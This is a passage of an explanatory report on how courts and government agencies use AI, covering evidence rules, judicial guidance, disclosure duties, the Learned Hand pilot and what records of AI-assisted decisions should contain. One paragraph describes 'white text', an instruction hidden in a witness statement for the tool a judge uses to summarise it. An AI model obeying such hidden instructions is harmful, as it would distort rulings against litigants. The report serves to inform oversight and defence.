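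The change would not exclude all AI output, because hearsay law has many exceptions, including one for routine business records. It would also avoid requiring an expert for every useful output. But the exceptions developed around reasons to trust people. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of a clerk's duty to record deliveries accurately, or of the risk of losing the job for getting them wrong. The committee thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with an AI process. Bellin's approach works well for the police officer's ChatGPT answer, which fits no obvious exception. For the accounting report, the judge would still need to examine the data and the error rate.

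### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario, Canada, is pursuing a similar reform for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes draft rules from a committee chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers, an appeal judge. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, the court could require the party to identify the system, its training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to provide proof that the result is valid and reliable. If a court finds that a party offered AI-generated material without disclosing that AI generated it, the material would be presumed inadmissible. In early November, Lauwers expected the revised text to be ready that month.

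The Ontario draft pays more attention to prompts than the American one. Lauwers contrasts asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues and asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The second wording could produce a more damaging answer from the same records. In the fraud trial, "find evidence that these payments were legitimate" would be similarly loaded.

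Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, which the law often protects, so the draft would not give the other side an automatic right to see them. A party could refuse to disclose a prompt, but the judge could then exclude the evidence as potentially distorted. This is a fair compromise, because the party chose to use the AI output and can withdraw it to keep the prompt private. A judge should also ask how many other prompts the party tried before getting a helpful answer, because disclosing a single prompt would not reveal that.

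### When the judge asks the chatbot

None of these tests applies when a judge uses AI to research the law, because evidence rules govern how parties prove facts. Judges have always consulted dictionaries, textbooks and earlier cases on their own. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote the best-known judicial defence of using chatbots this way in two separate opinions from 2024.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a landscaper installed an in-ground trampoline, and a child was injured on it. One question was whether the work counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. Judge Newsom found dictionaries didn't settle the matter, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which both indicated that it could count. The court decided the case on another ground, so the answers did not affect the result.

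Newsom argued that language models may help with the ordinary meaning of words because they learn from vast amounts of everyday writing. They are also cheap and easy to consult, and a judge can publish the question and the answer. He acknowledged that models hallucinate, that their training text may underrepresent some groups' speech, and that lawyers might search for a model or prompt that favours their side. He proposed using them alongside dictionaries and other tools, but not to decide cases.

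*United States v. Deleon* concerned whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. Newsom asked three models, ten times each, what the phrase means. The 30 answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, and he thought the small differences resembled those among ordinary speakers. He again wrote separately, and the court decided the case on existing precedent.

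The comparison with dictionaries is partly persuasive, because courts don't cross-examine a dictionary's editors either. Newsom also disclosed what he asked, so readers can repeat the test and criticise the wording. But agreement among 30 answers shows only that the models were consistent. The models may have learned from much of the same text, and later training may have moved their answers away from ordinary usage.

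Newsom used the models as evidence of how people speak, which is a question of fact even though it bears on the meaning of a legal text. A company that wants to prove what consumers understand by a name in a trademark dispute usually commissions a survey and calls an expert to defend the method. The other side can then challenge the sample and the questions. The parties in *Snell* and *Deleon* had no similar chance to challenge Newsom's prompts or the models' answers before his opinions appeared. A judge could give parties that chance by sending both sides the prompts and answers and inviting comments before deciding.

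The case for independent research is much weaker for disputed facts about the parties. A federal judge may accept a fact without proof only if it is not subject to reasonable dispute, and a party who asks is entitled to be heard on the point. A judge who asked a chatbot whether the builder's 400 payments look honest would bypass that protection. Something similar happened by accident with the Mississippi restraining order, which relied on statements attributed to four absent witnesses. If a party had offered those statements as evidence, the state's lawyers could have objected before the judge relied on them.

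## What checks and disclosure are now required?

Readers know what Judge Newsom asked the chatbots because he chose to publish his prompts, which few rules would have required. Courts and governments have written many rules about their own use of AI, though several of the best-known documents are only advice. Some ban certain uses, and nearly all call for a person to check the output. Some require disclosure of AI use, and a few require the organisation to keep drafts or logs.

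| Rule | Force | Disclosure of AI use | Drafts or logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts' interim guidance (2025) | Advice | Consider it | No known requirement |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales (2025) | Advice | Not generally expected | No requirement |
| California Rule 10.430 (2025) | Binding on state courts | Only for public material made entirely by AI | No requirement |
| California Standard 10.80 (2025) | Advice to judges | Consider it | No requirement |
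| Brazil's Resolution 615 (2025) | Binding on most courts | The judge's choice | Automatic internal log |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding on federal departments | Notice to the people affected | Departments document decisions |
| UK algorithmic transparency register | Mandatory for central government, by policy | Public entry for each tool | No requirement |
| California's police report law (2026) | Statute | Statement in the report | First draft and audit trail |

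### Bans and their exceptions

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025 but did not publish it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to Senator Grassley that October. Under the guidance, judges should be wary of delegating core functions to AI, such as deciding a case, and should take extreme care when using it on novel legal questions. They should verify all output independently and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

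Nothing had replaced this guidance by September 2026. The judiciary's AI task force had by then identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, with more expected within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. Meanwhile, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to a federal judge quoted in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

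Individual judges also set rules for their own chambers. A December 2025 survey by Jaitley and colleagues found that a third of federal judges permitted staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibited it, and a quarter had no official policy. These categories overlap, and a formal ban doesn't mean that a judge's chambers never use AI. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research in Westlaw, while one who "permitted and encouraged" it had a firm policy against AI writing orders or opinions.

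California considered a wider ban and rejected it. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), Rule 10.430 requires any court that doesn't prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by staff, and by judges for work other than deciding cases. Standard 10.80, which is advisory, covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases. The task force that drafted both gave its reasons in a report included with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025).

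Six of the 19 commenters on the draft wanted to ban AI from tasks such as writing opinions. The task force replied that a ban on any use that might affect the substance of a decision would also cover trusted research tools and grammar checkers. It thought California's code of judicial ethics probably already bars judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions, but it left the question to the ethics committees, so the limits of any prohibition are not yet defined.

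Resolution 615, which Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, is more specific. It prohibits courts from using systems that don't allow human review of their results. It also prohibits systems that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a judicial decision. A Brazilian judge therefore could not rely on a risk score from a tool like COMPAS in the way Wisconsin's courts allow.

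### What a person has to check

In England and Wales, the latest guidance for judges dates from October 2025. In the announcement on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) page, senior judges stress that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. According to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*, the guidance says that AI may help to summarise long texts and do administrative work, but that judges should not use it for legal research or analysis.

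UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) lists "white text" among the risks the guidance covers. This is text that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. A party could use it to hide an instruction in a witness statement for the tool a judge uses to summarise it. Rereading the summary wouldn't reveal the instruction, so the judge would have to compare the summary with the statement.

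The British government's plans already go further than this advice. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the Ministry of Justice will test AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants would analyse case material, identify cases ready for trial and conduct legal research. A specialised legal tool may be safer for research than the public chatbots that prompted the original warnings, but judges testing the assistants will need advice that distinguishes the two.

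California's rule requires "reasonable steps" to verify that AI material is accurate and to correct errors. The task force added the duty to correct errors after two commenters noticed that the draft required people only to review the output. It also removed the words "complete" and "incomplete", partly to make it possible to tell whether someone had complied. That makes the rule easier to apply, but a summary that omits an arrest can still count as accurate.

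The time available also limits how much can be checked. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Florida used an AI tool to research a question that came up during a hearing. A judge in that position can do little more than open one or two cited cases before ruling.

Some uses need less checking because mistakes are easy to correct. InternetUA reports that three federal appeals courts use AI to check whether tens of thousands of filings meet formatting and procedural requirements. If the software finds a fault, the clerk's office asks the party to refile. The software doesn't reject the appeal itself.

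Canada's directive requires government departments to rate the stakes of each system on a four-level scale. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them.

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave US federal agencies a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The safeguards include testing before use, human oversight and, where appropriate, a chance for human review. OMB's 2024 instructions also required agencies to notify people harmed by such decisions, but the 2025 instructions dropped that requirement. People who don't know that AI was involved are less likely to ask for a review.

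### What the Learned Hand tool does in California

The company Learned Hand sells courts an AI assistant that organises case materials, flags where lawyers exaggerate, and drafts orders and bench memos, which summarise a case and its legal issues for the judge. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, wants every judge and staff attorney to have an "AI clerk". LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) reports that the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use the assistant.

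CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that two of California's largest courts signed up in early 2026 for an AI tool that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The article, published in May, draws on interviews, contracts and emails.

| | Los Angeles County | Riverside County |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $314,000 | $10,000 |
| Users | Six judges and their research attorneys | Seven civil and probate attorneys |
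| Main tasks | Research, summaries of motions, help with tentative rulings | Research memos |
| Wider uses under discussion | Criminal, family and probate cases | Death penalty and parole cases |

Riverside's chief executive said staff there do not use the tool to draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions a judge may give the parties before hearing their arguments.

The Los Angeles contract allows much more than the court has tried. It covers motions to suppress evidence in criminal trials and requests for relief after conviction. A court spokesperson confirmed that it would also cover petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased, but said no such work had begun. One judge who had heard colleagues describe the idea feared that courts would get "stuck to that initial analysis". The guilt-rating experiments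 give this worry some support, because an early rating affected the final one.

The spokesperson also said that testing used motions judges had already decided, separately from live cases, and that the court was months or years from regularly using such a tool. Old motions are a good place to start because staff can count false citations and missed arguments without affecting anyone. But the contract allows tests on live cases, and both courts refused to say whether litigants knew about the testing.

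It is also hard to judge how well the tool works. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but had published no results by May. Los Angeles reviews the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and sound analysis. Los Angeles would not give CalMatters detailed criteria for extending the tool to criminal or family cases.

### Why the courts don't have to tell the parties

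California's task force first proposed requiring disclosure when AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a work provided to the public. Twelve of the 19 commenters wanted changes to the disclosure provisions. Some wanted courts to disclose any use of AI, while others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, including one who asked whether a short passage would count if it was important to the document.

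The task force decided that a definition would be premature and narrowed the duty instead. Rule 10.430 now requires disclosure only if the final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs". The court then has to name the system and describe how it was used. The duty covers a chatbot on a court's website, for example, but almost nothing that Learned Hand produces.

Suppose the tool writes a ten-page tentative ruling against a tenant, and a research attorney rewrites one sentence. The rule doesn't require a label because the ruling no longer consists entirely of AI output. If the tool writes a research memo instead, the rule doesn't require a label even if nobody changes a word, because the memo stays inside the court. If the judge uses the tool to decide the motion, only Standard 10.80 applies, which says the judge should "consider whether to disclose".

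Every provision in Standard 10.80 uses "should", which in California's court rules marks a recommendation, although the Business Wire announcement of the Los Angeles pilot describes judges as "bound by" the standard. The task force acknowledged that it could be hard to tell whether the rule or the standard applies when a staff attorney writes part of a judge's ruling.

Courts may adopt stricter policies than the rule requires, but the Los Angeles and Riverside courts did not. They require disclosure only for documents written entirely with AI.

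Many courts have stricter rules for lawyers' use of AI than for their own. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) describes judges' orders that require lawyers to disclose their use of AI and, in some cases, to name the tool and explain how they used it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring lawyers to certify that they either had not used AI or had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in 2024 after many lawyers objected that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

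The same argument is weaker when judges make it about their own orders, because nobody has the job of checking an order. If courts need to know when AI helped write a brief, the parties have at least as good a reason to know when it helped write the ruling.

### The case for keeping drafting help private

Judges have never had to disclose who helped them with a draft. Clerks and staff attorneys write memos and often whole first drafts, and the judge adopts the result by signing it. The parties can appeal if the reasons are bad, whoever wrote them. One American judge told Jaitley and colleagues, "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct." Under the guidance in England and Wales, judges likewise don't generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

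Confidential drafting also lets judges try out an argument and abandon it. If every AI draft were open to inspection, a losing party could search the discarded drafts for a sentence in its favour and argue that the judge had once agreed with it.

California's task force added that a label might mislead readers into thinking that no person had been involved, even if the label explained otherwise. A staff attorney who uses an AI research tool from an established legal publisher may create no more risk than one who uses the publisher's ordinary search. One superior court warned that mandatory disclosure could discourage staff from using AI where it was appropriate.

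These are good reasons not to label every minor use or publish every draft. But the comparison with clerks has limits. Lawyers know that judges have clerks and roughly what clerks do, but they may not know that a court is testing Learned Hand. A judge can also ask a clerk how she found a case and expect an honest answer, while a model's account of its reasoning may leave out what determined the result.

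A single AI tool can affect several levels of court, whereas a clerk's habits affect one judge's cases. The Michigan Supreme Court uses the tool Learned Hand, and if a trial court below it did too, the tool's output might omit the same argument in both courts. The appeal would then be a less independent check than it appears. The parties would need to know that both courts had used the tool to raise the problem.

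The need for confidential deliberation doesn't justify secrecy about the AI tools a court uses. The court could publish the name of each product, the tasks each is allowed to do and the results of its tests without revealing a judge's thinking in a particular case. It could also add a notice to a case when AI drafted the ruling or summarised disputed evidence. This would tell the parties what they most need to know without requiring labels for routine research and grammar checks.

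### What disclosure can achieve

Notice that AI was used gives a party a reason to check a decision more closely. A tenant's lawyer who knows that AI drafted a ruling can look up each cited case and compare the account of the evidence with the transcript. The humanities scholars whose grants were ended on the basis of ChatGPT's output had no such chance until their lawsuit forced the disclosure of the spreadsheet.

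A court order can disclose which AI software was used and still cite a case that doesn't exist, and many litigants have neither the time nor the legal database to check. If a court relies on disclosure instead of its own review, it shifts the work of checking to people who are less able to do it.

Labels also lose their value if they appear everywhere. Suppose a legal aid office receives 100 orders a month and can check ten of them closely. If ten carry an AI label, the office can start with those, but labels on all 100 wouldn't help it choose. This could easily happen under a rule that covers any use of AI, because AI has influenced the order of search results in Westlaw and Lexis for decades, according to UNC Law Library.

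People may also hide their AI use. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers used ChatGPT without telling anyone, so even under a duty to disclose, the order might have had the same false quotations and no label. Readers might have trusted it more because the label was missing. Penalizing people for admitting AI use would encourage more of them to hide it, which is a reason to punish unchecked errors and concealment more severely than honest disclosure.

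### Logs, drafts and public registers

Brazil's resolution relies less on judges to disclose their use of AI. Judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that generative AI helped draft it, but the court's internal system has to record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Auditors can then compare AI-assisted decisions with others without relying on judges' memories. The parties may still not learn that AI was used, and the internal system can't record a clerk's use of a chatbot on a personal phone.

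Since January 2026, California law has required any official police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program used. The officer must sign a statement that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any video or audio the AI used.

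The draft and the recording are much more useful than the label. Suppose a report states that a driver refused three orders to leave the car. A defence lawyer can count the orders in the video and, if the report is wrong, check the draft to see whether the error came from the software or the officer. Having to sign the report may make the officer more careful, but they can still sign it without watching the video again.

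Registers describe tools rather than individual decisions. The UK government requires its departments to publish an entry for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with them. Each entry explains what the tool is for and how officials use it. Someone refused a benefit can learn from the entry that the department uses the tool, but not what the tool did in their case. Canada's directive does more to explain individual decisions, because it requires notice that a system is involved and a meaningful explanation of the result.

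Most of these duties apply to officials, so they may not cover consultants who write reports for governments. Newfoundland and Labrador, which received Deloitte's healthcare plan with its false citations, has turned to a contract clause on AI use. Such a clause can give a government grounds to demand corrections or a refund, but staff still have to check the sources to discover a breach.

### Are people following the rules?

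California courts that allow AI had until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy on its use, and CalMatters found that a majority of the state's superior courts had one by the following May. There is little direct evidence of whether staff follow these policies. The task force had received suggestions for recordkeeping and documentation requirements but left them out because its invitation to comment had not covered those subjects. Without records, a court may find it hard to tell whether anyone took the "reasonable steps" its policy requires.

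The UK government made the register mandatory for departments in February 2024, but it held only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The register has grown since then, though the number of entries can't show how many tools are missing from it.

Training has also lagged. In the federal survey, 61% of judges said either that court administrators had not offered them AI training or that they weren't sure. About three quarters of those who remembered an offer attended, so the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of offers rather than reluctance. The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025) reports that New York's policy makes training mandatory and limits judges and staff to approved AI products. Yet the National Center for State Courts told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court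 system that had specifically mandated AI training for judges. The centre either overlooked New York or understood the requirement differently, which suggests that even specialists have trouble keeping track of these rules.

A litigant who discovers a breach may have few remedies. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld a judge's immunity from a lawsuit over the alleged use of AI to write a ruling. The usual remedies are an appeal or a complaint about the judge's conduct, and both are difficult for someone who can't find out whether the judge used AI.

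## What should the record of an AI-assisted decision contain?

The record of an AI-assisted decision has to let someone who wasn't there, such as an appeal judge or the person who lost, reconstruct, check and contest the decision. An audit trail isn't enough, because it can prove that an official used AI without showing whether the decision was sound.

### Ten questions

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the result, see its limits, repeat the decision (or see why nobody can), and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

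1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the answer not already settled?
3. What material did the decision-maker use?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the result, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the result not establish?
8. What has to stay true for the result to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
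10. On what grounds, and where, can someone challenge it?

Brandes checked whether each of the ten questions was necessary by imagining a record that answered only the other nine and asking what a reader could no longer do. Without the seventh, for example, someone might read a refusal based on excess savings as a finding of fraud. No readers tried out these records, so the case for each question rests on argument alone. Brandes also had their own record format in mind when writing the questions.

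The questions do reveal gaps in a format that other people designed, the EU's public database of platforms' statements of reasons. The database has no place for four of the answers: why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, and how to challenge it. Brandes examined 25 published statements, and only two touched on any of these in their free text. The lack of a place for how to challenge the decision may matter less than it seems, because the law requires platforms to include that information in their notices to users, which Brandes didn't examine.

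### Complete forms and false records

Software can easily check that a record is complete, but passing that check shows very little. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, each with one defect. Standard validation rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section, but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or contradictions. Extra checks that Brandes had designed to catch these defects caught all 113. But even a check for blank fields would accept one real statement in which a platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

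Brandes also built two records to defeat every check. One falsely described a split vote as unanimous, and only a separate log of the votes would expose it. The other truthfully recorded a decision in which the system had misapplied its own rule for changes made to a clinical trial after enrolment began. The record gave a start date later than the change, so a reader could find the mistake by applying the rule to the dates. A sufficient record can therefore document a wrong decision and still let someone correct it.

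### TRACE, PROV and assurance cases

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, with fields for the claim, the evidence, the assumptions that connect them, the objections, and whatever is missing. One example is the argument that schools should fund music lessons because pupils who take them score higher in maths. In the record, this argument is split into three claims. The link between lessons and scores is accepted if the data support it. The claim that lessons *cause* higher scores is deferred, and the record lists the evidence that would settle it, such as a randomised trial. The recommendation is rejected as stated because it depends on the unproven causal claim.

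This would suit policy papers, where the step from a correlation to a recommendation is often weak. But Brandes points out that TRACE has no field for how long a decision lasts or how to appeal it, and TRACE's verdict on a claim doesn't authorise anyone to act. Chang and Chang haven't yet tested whether TRACE improves decisions. They also acknowledge the same limit that Brandes found: "Gates verify field consistency, not field truth."

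*PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording where things came from, describes entities (such as documents), the activities that used or produced them, and the agents responsible. For an AI summary of a benefit file, it could record that a named model produced the summary from the file on a certain date, on behalf of a certain official.

A record that a model received a file doesn't show whether the model's summary is accurate or how much of the file influenced it. The record might truthfully show that the model received all 60 pages, although page 40 had no effect on the summary. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. Under W3C's standard, whoever writes the record decides what counts as derivation.

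An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular setting. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) shows how to draw one. The main claim goes at the top, such as that a summary tool is accurate enough for benefit files. The supporting claims go below it, followed by the evidence, with the assumptions marked. Reviewers can attach challenges to any part. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason whenever someone dismisses a challenge, so that others can audit the dismissal.

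Solozobov (2026) points out in *DEMM-Bench* that assurance cases usually concern a whole system. An agency could use an assurance case to justify buying the tool, but good evidence that 99% of the tool's summaries are accurate wouldn't show a claimant that the summary in her case was.

### A benefit refusal

Suppose T. Reed applies for a benefit that is closed to anyone with savings above £16,000. A language model summarises her 60-page file, and an official, K. Shaw, refuses the claim. This invented record has a row for each claim on which the refusal depends:

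| | Statement | Source passage | Check, and by whom | Confidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed claimed on 14 April 2026 | Form, page 1: date stamp | Shaw opened the page | 95–99% | The date that matters for the other rows |
| 2 | The limit that day was £16,000 | Regulation 5, as in force on 14 April | Shaw looked it up in the official database | 95–99% | The threshold |
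| 3 | Reed had £9,900 in a current account | Page 22: "Ms T Reed. Balance 14 April: £9,900" | Shaw compared the name, date and sum | 95–99% | The total |
| 4 | Reed had £8,500 in a savings account | Page 31: "Balance 14 April: £8,500" | Software matched the date and sum | 96%, the model's own untested figure | The total |
| 5 | None of the savings are exempt | Form, page 6: "No" to question 14 | Shaw read the answer | 80–95% | Counting the full total |

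The conclusion follows from the rows: £9,900 + £8,500 = £18,400, which is above £16,000. The rest of the record covers how Shaw and the model produced the decision, and what Reed can do about it:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | K. Shaw refused this claim on 12 May 2026 |
| System | Product, model version, instructions and search settings, with a digital fingerprint |
| Prompt | "List the claimant's savings and draft a refusal if they exceed £16,000." |
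| Output as received | "Ms Reed has £18,400 in two accounts (pages 22 and 31)", with the draft letter attached |
| Shaw's changes | Corrected the claim date from 16 to 14 April; deleted a sentence accusing Reed of hiding money |
| Evidence against | Page 40, letter from Reed: "I do Mum's banking for her." Set aside because it doesn't mention savings |
| Limits | Not a finding of dishonesty; Reed can claim again if her savings fall |
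| Repeating the decision | Anyone with the file can redo the sum, but a new AI summary might differ |
| Challenge | To a different official within one month, on the facts or the rule |

The agency would probably have to arrange its own fingerprint of the full set-up, meaning a code calculated from the contents that changes if they do. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running AI models and agents, and found none that recorded such a fingerprint by default. Many of the AI platforms kept version numbers, but someone can change what a version number refers to without changing the number.

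### Finding the false row

Row 4 is false. The balance is correct, but the top of page 31 names the account holder as Mrs J. Reed, the claimant's mother. The quotation in the record is genuine but leaves out her name.

Row 4 is the best place for a reviewer to start, because it is the only row that no person checked. Its confidence figure looks as good as the others, so the record has to show where each figure came from. The letter on page 40 is also worth checking, because the prompt asked only for savings and a refusal and didn't include an instruction to look for evidence that the money belonged to someone else.

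Without the mother's account, Reed's savings are £9,900, which is £6,100 below the limit, so the only reason for the refusal no longer holds. Even if Reed owned half of that account, her savings would be £14,150, still below the limit. The agency then has to decide the claim again, and might still refuse it if Reed fails another condition that Shaw never examined.

Errors in the savings figures would change the result only if together they overstated the total by at least £2,400. If Reed's own account had held £9,600 instead of £9,900, for example, the original total would still have been well over the limit.

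Shaw should leave row 4 as it is and add the correction as a new entry linked to it, as in Chang and Chang's format, so a reader can still see what the decision relied on in May. Keeping both entries would also help the agency search for other refusals in which the tool assigned a relative's account to the claimant.

### Letting the claimant contest it

If the agency sent Reed the claims table, she could find the error faster than any reviewer, because she knows whose account it is. She wouldn't need a lawyer or a legal database to point it out. A letter stating only that her savings exceed the limit would leave her guessing which money the agency had counted.

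People often don't get this information. *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*, an event announcement from SOAS University of London, says asylum applicants aren't told when caseworkers use the Home Office's AI tools on their claims. EIN, an immigration law news service, reports a legal opinion that these tools create new text for the caseworker to consider rather than just indexing the sources. An applicant who has only the interview transcript therefore can't see everything the caseworker read.

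Even a good record doesn't give anyone a right to challenge the decision, as Brandes acknowledges. Reed also needs an official or tribunal with the power to change the result, and enough time to reach them.

### What the checking costs

The time needed to make the record depends mainly on how many statements someone checks. Suppose the AI summary contains 30 statements, and comparing each one with its cited page takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 90 minutes. Searching the file for evidence against the conclusion would take another ten minutes, and writing the rest of the record would take five, because software can save the prompt, output and system version automatically.

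| Minutes per decision | Check all 30 statements | Check the five in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing statements with sources | 90 | 15 |
| Searching for evidence against | 10 | 10 |
| Completing the record | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 105 | 30 |

Checking only the five statements saves 75 minutes per decision. Over 10,000 decisions a year, that is 12,500 hours, or the work of about eight full-time staff at 1,500 hours each.

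The asylum pilot gives a rough idea of whether officials have time for this. The Home Office tool saved 23 minutes per transcript, so five source checks at three minutes each would leave eight. Checking every statement would take far longer than the tool saved. Looking for contrary evidence and writing reasons would take another 15 minutes, more than the eight remaining, but an official should do both with or without AI. The saving also depends on page references. If the summary lacks them and each check takes eight minutes instead of three, five checks would take 40 minutes and the tool would no longer save time.

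An official can choose the statements by asking, for each one, whether the decision would change if it were false. The official also has to test combinations of statements. If both of Reed's balances were £1,300 too high, neither error alone would change the result, but correcting both would bring the total down to £15,800.

This method can't find what the summary omits. The summary didn't mention Reed's mother, so checking all 30 of its statements might not have led Shaw to page 40. The ten-minute search should therefore be the last step to drop. The record should also mark the 25 unchecked statements as unchecked, because a false remark about Reed's household might not affect this claim but could decide her next one if someone copies it.

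An agency can reserve its most demanding checks for the most serious or doubtful cases, as Chang and Chang propose for their own format. If a second official spends 20 minutes on one decision in ten, this adds an average of two minutes per decision.

### Long logs, flattering records and private data

A complete log can overwhelm the reader. Reed doesn't need thousands of lines of system events, and having them may give false comfort. Solozobov tested this with 64 artificial sets of AI-agent records, some with information removed. Methods that treated the presence of a log as enough wrongly approved 75% of them. A method that looked for specific facts, such as who acted and under what authority, never wrongly approved any, but its answers were right only 56% of the time on average, so this kind of automatic checking is still far from reliable.

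The best reply is to put the short table first and keep the log behind it. This works well for length, but it lets the official choose which rows to include. If Shaw had left out the letter on page 40, the table would have been shorter and more convincing. A reviewer therefore needs access to the whole file, and should sometimes read it without starting from the table.

The objection that people will write records to look good is harder to answer. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who worked with algorithmic systems. Of the 58 who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the change positive. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One respondent described colleagues changing records in bulk to meet performance targets, then changing them back after the audit. These are self-reports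 from an online panel, so they don't show how common falsification is.

Adding more required fields does little to prevent false entries. An official can record opening a page that they never opened, and a language model can fill in every field in seconds. Tamper-proof logs help only partly, because they protect existing entries but can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that showing nothing is missing requires a second record that the writer of the first doesn't control.

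In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent's own log shows that someone clicked to confirm a particular email. But the mail system shows that the email was delivered, and the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Those two records are enough to disprove the firm's statement. If part of the server's log were lost, the verdict on the emails covered by the missing part should be "undecidable", and the firm couldn't count them as approved.

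Shaw's agency could similarly compare the "check" column with the document system's own log of which pages Shaw opened. This is a stronger reply, though opening a page doesn't prove that Shaw read it. The agency must also have kept the log, whereas the police notes of the Dutch meeting were discarded. According to Zhao, the EU's logging duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as deciding benefits. These duties will produce more records of this kind, but they don't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

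Records also expose personal data. This one contains the bank details of Reed and of her mother, who made no claim. The agency can restrict the full version to the people deciding or contesting the claim and publish only general information about the tool and its error rates. This keeps the bank details from being published, but it doesn't help Shaw. The record logs every page Shaw opened, and managers could easily use that log to measure how fast Shaw works. A rule limiting the log's use to audits would help if the agency enforced it.

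Judges worry that a record will reveal their private deliberations. Most of the claims table wouldn't reveal these, because a judgment should already identify its evidence and legal authorities. Prompts and discarded drafts are more sensitive, and a court could seal them unless an appeal court has reason to look. But sealing would be most harmful if a judge's prompt suggested the outcome, because a party who can't see the prompt would struggle to give the appeal court a reason to unseal it.
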